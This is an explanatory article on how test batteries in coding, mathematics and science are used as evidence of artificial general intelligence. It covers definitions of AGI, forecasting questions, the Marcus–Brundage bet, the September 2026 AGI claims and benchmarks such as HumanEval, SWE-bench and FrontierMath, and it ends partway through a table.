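# Test batteries for artificial general intelligence: coding, mathematics and science tasks as evidence

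## What is a multi-domain test battery for AGI, and why build one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. Authors disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform. A multi-domain test battery is a set of tests of different abilities. Evaluators give all the tests to the same system and interpret the results together to judge whether it has general intelligence or only specialised skills. The usual domains are coding, mathematics and science.

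Some researchers, forecasters and AI companies treat strong results across coding, mathematics and science as evidence that a system has general intelligence. Critics say these results show skill at particular tests, which may not carry over to other work.

The disagreement gained practical importance in September 2026, when OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said that AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and researchers have no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

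### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. It described systems that would match or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. These systems did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people at running a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

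The phrase reached AI research by a separate route. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious attempts to build human-level AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense", as he told MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, in the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues date this to 2001 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel remembers it as "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In the book, published in 2007, the editors described AGI as AI that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and can learn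 to solve problems unknown to it when it was built.

Goertzel liked that the term "AGI" recalls the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He was less happy with the word "general", since every real system will be better at some kinds of problems than at others. If that is right, generality comes in degrees, and someone has to decide how much is enough.

Definitions of AGI vary widely. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), compares nine of them. Legg and Goertzel later described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which leaves open which tasks and which people. Murray Shanahan asked for a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. François Chollet also emphasizes learning, and defines intelligence by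 how efficiently a system acquires new skills. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That gives an evaluator something to measure, but Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value.

Definitions of AGI differ widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year were already AGIs, because they could discuss almost any topic and carry out many kinds of task. One of the definitions listed in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. People using these two definitions could agree on what a 2023 chatbot can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

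Hanna and Bender (2025) draw the harshest conclusion from this in *The Myth of AGI*, where they call AGI a vague term whose definitions mostly suit the economic interests of those who say they are building it. Commercial interest may well explain some of the variety, and OpenAI's definition comes close to describing what a company sells. But all nine definitions in the DeepMind comparison stress generality to some degree, and much of the difference between them is in the level of performance they also require.

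### How many things, and how well

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser distinguishes how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them, which people often confuse when they talk about "AGI". Musser contrasts a pocket calculator with the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. The calculator does arithmetic faster and more reliably than any person but can do almost nothing else. The early language models were barely articulate, yet a user could ask them about nearly anything.

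Morris and colleagues call the first generality and the second performance, and they use them as the two axes of a grid. Their examples below reflect their judgment in 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
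| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None yet |

(The calculator sits below the grid, at Level 0, because they do not count it as AI.)

A system's rating is the minimum level it reaches across most tasks. A Competent AGI must at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may do far better on a few. The comparison includes only adults who have the relevant skill, so for English writing the group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues judged the language models of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and so rated them Level 1 overall.

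The grid also makes the disagreement over definitions easier to follow. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging AGI, Legg's and Shanahan's at Competent, and OpenAI's at Exceptional. Much of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is therefore about which row counts as AGI.

These definitions require a system to show that it can do the tasks, including ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They deliberately don't require consciousness, a robot body or actual deployment in the economy. A test battery could therefore detect AGI in principle, since an evaluator only has to watch what the system does.

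Morris and colleagues' scheme treats breadth more crudely than level, classing a system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, and they grade generality itself in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Morris and colleagues also declined to propose a benchmark, and left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), no institution has a settled procedure for choosing the tests or revising the levels, so both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme.

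### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a model gets a problem right when its answer exactly matches the stored one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K to distinguish the questions from the ability they stand for, multi-step mathematical reasoning. A battery combines several such tests. GSM8K, a programming test and a chemistry exam would make a small battery if researchers gave all three to the same model and looked at the scores together.

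Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that the models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. A developer who cites high BBQ accuracy as evidence of low bias may largely be showing that the model reasons well.

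A human baseline is the set of scores that a described group of people gets on the same tasks under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues, for example, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. This group differs from the skilled adults in the Levels of AGI grid, although both proposals come from Google DeepMind. A system might beat most secondary-school graduates at calculus and still lose to nearly everyone who uses calculus at work, so "human-level" means little unless one knows which humans. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, therefore asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and what resources the participants had. However, *HumanVQA* (2026) audited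 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text, and found that 52 gave no human baseline.

A test is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. HumanEval, a once-standard set of programming problems, saturated quickly. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best model on each of 60 benchmarks with the gap that chance alone could produce, and found that nearly half were saturated. They add that saturation is not always bad, since a valid test may saturate because models have solved the task it poses.

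Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, given a short snippet of one task description, produced the exact code change in the reference answer. OpenAI compares contamination to showing students the questions and solutions before an exam. Those students may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

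The last element is the harness, the software around a model during a test, such as its tools, memory and instructions. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, the AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Six months before Astra's release, Burnell and colleagues conceded that if a model's measured intelligence depends on its harness, that is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use and its parts are increasingly hard to separate.

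### Why one test is not enough

A test in a single domain, however hard, can't distinguish a general system from a specialist in that domain. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. It played chess at the level of the top one per cent of skilled players and could do nothing else. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "What would count as AGI really arriving?"), recalls that this victory, like Watson's on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and AlphaGo's at Go, briefly persuaded people that general intelligence was close.

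In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. The conversation can cover any subject, but Morris and colleagues note that in practice the results often reflect how easy people are to fool.

The other way around the problem is to set several unrelated tasks. Gary Marcus proposed five: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Specialising as narrowly as a chess engine would help with at most one of these. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of them may show that a system is not an AGI, but doubt that passing all five would show that it is. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) expresses the same idea mathematically. A system's score for each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory, is its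 worst result on any battery in that family, and the system reaches a given level only if it clears the threshold in every family.

Another reason to use several tests is that individual tests become less useful over time. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that the best models' scores on the public part of that test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An evaluator with several tests of each ability can retire one and keep measuring. Burnell and colleagues want each ability tested through tasks with different structures, including multiple-choice and open-ended ones, because the peculiarities of one task can inflate or depress a score.

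### Why coding, mathematics and science

Programming problems have become a standard test and Marcus's kitchen has not, partly because a computer can check the answers to programming problems. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real fault that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change. The evaluators then run two sets of tests that the model has not seen: some that failed on the old code and should now pass, and others that passed before and should still pass if the change broke nothing else. Mathematics problems with a numerical answer and exam-style science questions with one accepted answer are even simpler to mark. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score and only 13.0% used any human ratings. Judging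 a summary of a novel or a piece of advice takes people, who are slow and expensive and may disagree.

These subjects also let test-writers make the problems much harder without changing how they mark the answers. GSM8K covers only grade-school arithmetic, while FrontierMath Tier 4 has problems that are hard for professional mathematicians. GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 97.6% on Tier 4. It is much less clear what an expert-level test of tact would look like, or who would certify the answers.

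Companies also pay for software and scientific research, so scores in these areas are relevant to definitions of AGI like OpenAI's, which use economically valuable work as the standard. SWE-bench tasks, for example, are repairs that programmers actually made. OpenAI also uses such scores to track progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models.

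These are good reasons to test coding, mathematics and science, but they don't show that the three together make up general intelligence. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that easily automated measures may miss skills people would value in an AGI. Burnell and colleagues surveyed the tests available in 2026 and found many useful ones for problem solving and world knowledge, but large gaps for attention, learning and social cognition.

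## Which batteries have been proposed, and what counts as passing?

Several proposals for recognising AGI set a pass mark in advance. Forecasters wrote two of the best known, because they cannot score predictions of when AGI will arrive without first agreeing on what counts as AGI. Another comes from a bet between a sceptic and an optimist.

### The Metaculus questions

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January 2020 on Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts for accuracy. The question lists four things that a single AI system would have to do. A companion question omits the word "weakly" and sets four harder conditions. Its full text is in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on Manifold, another forecasting site.

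| Area | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award for text-only conversation | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can also send images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd sentences | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average |
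| Mathematics or coding | Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS at the first attempt |
| Acting in an environment | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours' worth of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from written instructions |

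A Winograd sentence contains a pronoun that readers can interpret only if they know something about the world. In "the table would not go through the doorway because it was too wide", "it" means the table. If "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" means the doorway. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game, the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from its score gets very little feedback. The 100-hour limit stops a developer from making up for slow learning with enormous amounts of practice. The limit on SAT exams serves a similar purpose for mathematics.

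MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and APPS is a set of programming problems. Each MMLU subject has its own minimum, so a system can't offset a low score in physics with a high one in law. On APPS, only the first program counts, so the developer can't generate a hundred and submit the best. The model car task also tests vision and dexterity, which no written exam covers.

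In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask difficult questions meant to favour the human participants and expose the machine. Metaculus's stronger question does not specify how many judges a test needs or how many the system must fool. The site's administrators decide whether a test was well designed, and the system needs to pass only once. A later, more exact Metaculus question requires judges and human participants who know how AI systems tend to fail. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.

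### Why one system must do everything

Both questions require a single "unified" system. Otherwise, a developer could meet all the conditions by putting a chatbot, a mathematics program and a game-playing program behind one menu. The system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and name the parts while it builds the car. According to the stronger question, this requirement is not meant to test introspection.

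The rule excludes a collection of separate programs but allows training for the specific tasks. A developer could further train an existing language model on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be one neural network with no separable parts, and it could talk about all three tasks, but it might be no better than before at a fourth. Passing is good evidence of generality only if the developer did not build the system to pass, and neither question includes that condition.

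The rule is also hard to apply to recent AI agents, which often call other programs. A language model could hand the car assembly to a separate robot controller and still describe the progress of the work well by reading the controller's reports. The word "unified" doesn't settle whether this is one system using a tool or two specialized systems working together, so the answer is a matter of judgment.

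### Which conditions current systems meet

Language models have scored above the weaker question's thresholds for Winograd sentences and SAT mathematics for some years. But a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so an ordinary frontier model would fail the SAT condition as written, however good it is at mathematics. Specialised programs have beaten *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the unified rule excludes them. A general model would have to learn the game from the screen within the time limit.

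On the stronger question, the best models passed an average of 90% on MMLU some time ago. Errors in the answer key make the minimum of 75% in every subject harder to meet. Some subjects, including virology, have many such errors, and a model loses marks for a correct answer when the key is wrong. Current models can probably meet the APPS condition, but this is difficult to check because developers now mostly report newer coding tests.

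The model car task looks furthest from being passed, although general-purpose models are improving quickly at controlling robots. In August 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 could not do a set of tasks with a four-legged robot. In May 2026 Opus 4.7 did all but one of them by itself in under ten minutes. The exception involved repositioning a ball, which takes much less dexterity than assembling a model car's small parts.

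Both questions were still open in mid-2026. Metaculus forecasters then gave central estimates of 3 September 2027 for the weaker question (range September 2026 to November 2029) and 8 November 2030 for the stronger one (range March 2028 to October 2036). In October 2025 the central estimates had been 17 October 2027 and June 2033, so the expected date moved six weeks earlier for the weaker question and about two and a half years earlier for the stronger one.

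One likely reason is that the weaker question now depends as much on whether anyone will run the tests as on what AI can do. Someone must have a system that meets the conditions and describe it publicly, but no company has much to gain from limiting a model's exposure to SAT exams or organising a Loebner-style contest. The stronger question has rules that make it easier to resolve. A demonstration, a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts would be enough. A general announcement that AGI has arrived would not be, because the developers' statement has to address these particular criteria.

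### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters.
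2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions about plot and motive that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary-language description or by talking with a non-expert. Gluing together existing libraries doesn't count.
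7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human involvement.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement.
10. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Four of these come from Marcus's earlier list of five. The kitchen has gone, so a system could do all ten without a body.

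Brundage wins if a panel of judges finds that AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. To break even on average, Brundage needs a 10 in 11 chance of winning, or about 91%. The odds reflect his confidence, which forecasters did not share. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. But forecasters on the site also gave a 90% chance that AI would be able to do the proof task before 2030.

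The list of ten tasks has one coding task (task 6), one science task (task 9) and one proof task (task 10). Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. He has a stake in the answer, and the judges don't have to rule until the end of 2027.

The proof task is the one that has most plausibly been met. Within days of Marcus's post, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI used Astra to put the proof into formal language and verify it. Few proofs would be a harder test, but the task covers "arbitrary" proofs, so the judges will want to see success on many others. The proposed solution also bears on the science task, since an AI system produced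 it. The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical result is a scientific discovery, and whether this one is paradigm-shifting.

The coding task is hard to judge for a different reason. AI agents write programs longer than 10,000 lines, but passing a set of tests shows only that those tests found no bugs. A panel that took "bug-free" literally would reject most commercial software written by people.

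Critics also object that some tasks demand too much. A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post pointed out that very few people can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, and called tasks 7 to 9 close to superintelligence. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research and consulting firm Forrester, makes a similar criticism and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. The scoring supports the objection, because a system that did everything on the list except the book, the screenplay and the discovery would score seven and fail, so winning the bet for AI requires at least one achievement of prize-winning calibre.

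That makes the list a poor test of whether AI has reached the level of a typical skilled adult, which Morris and colleagues call Competent AGI. Passing would be strong evidence, but a system could fail and still do most people's intellectual work.

The bet also differs from the Metaculus questions in what has to pass, because its wording refers to "AI systems", in the plural. One system could write the screenplay and another could check the proofs, so eight specialized systems could win the bet for Brundage without any of them being general. Marcus used a stricter standard in a forecast recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, where he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage count at least eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. That is reasonable if one system achieves all eight,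 but much less so if the successes are spread over several.

### Testing competence at whole jobs

Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, argues that researchers want AGI to do arbitrary human jobs but measure progress with narrow exercises. Instead of a list of separate tasks, Hawkins proposes a version of Nils Nilsson's older Employment Test, in which a system does an entire job. This version is limited to work that needs only a computer, and it borrows the checks that data scientists use before a business such as a bank relies on a statistical model. The main purpose is to find out whether a system can do work when it hasn't already seen the answer.

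In "out-of-time" testing, evaluators train a system only on material from before a chosen date, then give it the sources behind a later piece of research and see whether it can produce something equivalent. Hawkins's example is the Bitcoin white paper, which combined the work of many researchers to solve an open problem and required no laboratory. In "group" testing, evaluators remove a subject from the training text in one language but leave it in others. The system then has to write a textbook on that subject in the language where it is missing.

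The third test is a simulated office job. The system processes documents according to a manual, and in a small number of cases the rules conflict. A competent worker would ask for more information or refer the case to a manager, and the test checks whether the system does the same. Hawkins varies how much help the instructions give. In the easiest version, the instructions list the two rules that may conflict and the possible responses. In the hardest version, the only instruction is to process the documents in the inbox according to the manual.

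Checking whether a system stops and asks when it should is an improvement on exams that reward a guess. But the paper contains designs rather than results, and it doesn't set pass marks or specify how many jobs a system would have to do to count as general. The Bitcoin test would require developers to train a large model on nothing written since 2008, which would be costly. Evaluators could instead use research that appeared after an existing model's training data ended. Either way, experts would have to decide whether the system's paper was as good as the original.

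### The scores that companies publish

The battery most people see is the set of results a company publishes when it releases a model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published results on reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. It reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. Astra also scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

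This covers more kinds of work than either Metaculus question, but it has no pass mark. Nobody announced beforehand what score on OSWorld would count towards AGI, or whether 97.6% in mathematics could make up for 41.4% on AutomationBench. The company also chooses which tests to report. TechSpot (2026) noted that Astra had near-perfect scores on several tests but was behind Anthropic's Claude in other areas.

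Test conditions matter too. The harness affected Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, also reports that five metrics changed after the launch. A release suite is useful for comparing a model with its rivals and predecessors, but a reader who treats it as a test of AGI has to set the threshold after the scores are known.

### The claims of September 2026

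OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He emphasised Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets often faster than any person.

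On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", his second such declaration of the year. The Next Web (2026) reported that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and that the rest of the post was about how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used. The number of chips is not evidence for the claim, though Huang's commercial interest doesn't make it false.

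Neither man referred to any of the batteries described above. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Brockman had pointed to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do but Astra could not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

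The AGI Society, which is associated with the AGI research conference and journal, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with existing proposals for tests. It drew on a 2020 survey and added more recent proposals, then listed what each test measures alongside the public evidence about Astra. It did not write a new definition or run new experiments.

The comparison starts with Turing's imitation game and includes the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. Several proposals are physical or social, such as Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar house, and the Robot Student Test, in which a machine takes a university degree. Newer entries include DeepMind's Levels of AGI, the Marcus–Brundage list, and measures of how long a task an AI agent can finish alone. The Society also considered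 benchmarks for Atari games, robots, scientific discovery and self-driving cars.

The Society found evidence for Astra on several of the abilities that researchers have suggested as parts or signs of general intelligence. For others, nobody had tested Astra directly. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the table lists only "Prior GPT evidence". Missing results don't count as failures, so the comparison does not show whether Astra is an AGI. It also sets no threshold for how many tests a system would need to pass. The proposals come from people with different ideas of intelligence, and a robot that could make coffee in any kitchen might be poor at mathematics.

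The Society also warned against crediting one system with the achievements of another. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but only the formalisation and checking are evidence about Astra. The same caution applies to "Prior GPT evidence", because a newer model may well keep its predecessors' abilities, but only a test of Astra can confirm that it has kept them.

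## What do the coding, mathematics and science tests ask, and how are they scored?

Coding, mathematics and science tests have become much harder since 2020. Early tests involved writing single functions and answering school exam questions, while recent ones include long command-line tasks and problems that professors drew from their own research.

### Writing a function

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. It has 164 hand-written problems in the programming language Python. Each gives a function's name and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the code. In an easy problem, the model must write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, which takes only one line of code. Codex got it right about nine times in ten. A harder problem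 supplies a function that scrambles text by rotating its characters in groups of three, and the model must write a function that unscrambles it. Codex got that right about once in 200 attempts.

Evaluators mark the code with unit tests, small programs that call the function with a known input and compare the output with the correct one. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The model does not see the tests while it works, and its code must pass all of them. Many earlier evaluators compared the text of a program with a reference answer, but two correct programs can look very different. Chen and colleagues found that faulty programs often resembled the reference more closely than working ones did.

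*A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) points out that this kind of marking depends heavily on the quality of the tests. If a function should sort a list but every list in the tests is already in order, a program that returns its input unchanged would pass. Unit tests also don't measure whether another programmer could read or maintain the code.

In July 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems, while GPT-3, the general model it came from, solved none. By 2024 the leading models solved more than 90%. Chen and colleagues compared only AI models, so HumanEval has no human baseline.

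### Counting repeated attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail a problem and then solve it on the next attempt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the unit tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate n programs for each problem, where n is larger than k, and count the number that are correct, c. They then calculate how often a random selection of k programs from those n would include a correct one. This estimate varies less by chance than one based on only k programs per problem.

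There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs from n. A selection fails only if all k programs come from the n − c incorrect ones, and C(n − c, k) selections do. The proportion of selections that fail is C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), so for one problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

The score for the whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them work. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, which is the proportion of correct programs. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 selections of five programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only incorrect programs. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

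The formula above is unbiased because any five of the ten programs are a fair sample of five independent attempts. Calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ (about 0.83) instead would treat 0.30 as the model's true success rate, and this method gives too low a figure on average. The 0.30 is an estimate from ten programs, and errors in it do not cancel out when one raises the failure rate to the fifth power.

The choice of k can greatly change a score. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. But a user who receives 100 programs still has to find one that works, usually without a set of unit tests. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a program, using a further-trained version of Codex. It solved 77.5% of the problems when they used the unit tests to choose a program, and 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability.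 Pass@100 is therefore relevant when a reliable checker is available, but pass@1 is closer to what most users get.

### Repairing software and working at a command line

APPS (2021) has 10,000 problems from programming websites, half of them for testing. They range from beginners' exercises to competition problems. For each one, the model writes a complete program that reads an input and prints an answer. APPS uses two scores. Strict accuracy counts only programs that pass every unit test, and the best early model, GPT-Neo, scored about 1%. The other score is the percentage of unit tests passed, which can overstate a model's ability because a program that always prints "no" might pass half the tests on a yes-or-no problem.

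SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair faults in real software without breaking anything else. The model has to find the right place to make a change in a project that may contain thousands of files, whereas a HumanEval problem fits on one screen. The original version, published in October 2023, has 2,294 tasks, of which the best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that software developers had checked, and reported 33.2% for GPT-4o. The best score was about 81% when OpenAI abandoned the test in February 2026, citing faulty and leaked tasks. Neither version has a score for programmers working under the same conditions as the models.

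Terminal-Bench tests models on longer jobs, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a computer system. The model types commands into a terminal and reads the results. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 includes a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, tests that check whether the model completed the job, and a reference solution. The reference solution shows that the task is possible, but not how many people could do it.

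Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench are not comparable. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), GPT-5.5 with the benchmark's standard software solved 21 of 36 sampled tasks from version 2.0, or 58.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on version 4.0, at 57.9%. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only 37.3% on version 4.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.5, so version 4.0 is probably much harder.

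In MirrorCode, a coding test from the research organisations Epoch AI and METR, models may work for weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Some of these programs are tens of thousands of lines long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the best model had scored 56%.

### From school arithmetic to FrontierMath

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, has about 8,500 word problems. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must work out the total. The model can write any amount of working, but the scoring program checks only whether the final number is 72. The best system in the original paper, a version of GPT-3 with a second model to choose among its answers, solved about 55% of the problems. Leading models scored above 95% in 2024. OpenAI thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem,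 but did not measure a human baseline.

MATH, also from 2021, has 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, including 5,000 for testing. The best model in the original paper scored 6.9%. The human baseline came from a handful of university students. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% on a 500-problem subset in September 2024.

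Epoch AI created FrontierMath because the best models were becoming hard to tell apart on GSM8K and MATH. It launched in November 2024 with about 300 unpublished problems in three tiers (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, roughly "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen"). Tier 1 is about as hard as a difficult undergraduate or olympiad problem, Tier 2 is at graduate level, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems an early doctoral student works on. The leading models initially solved less than 2%. By September 2025, GPT-5 had the best average score, 24.83%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

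Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers turned their own short research projects into problems whose answers a computer could check. One of them, Yang-Hui He (2026), recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that the answer had to be one exact number with at least 20 or so digits. In a public sample by Ken Ono, the solver must identify two prime numbers from a list of conditions, find the value that a complicated expression approaches, and use it to calculate an integer of about 70 digits. Yang-Hui He writes that mathematicians outside number theory would struggle to understand the question.

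Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* also allows other mathematical objects as answers. The model can run Python code as it works, and it submits a short program that returns the answer. A correct answer scores one point, and an incorrect one scores zero.

| Date | System | Tier 4 result |
|---|---|---|
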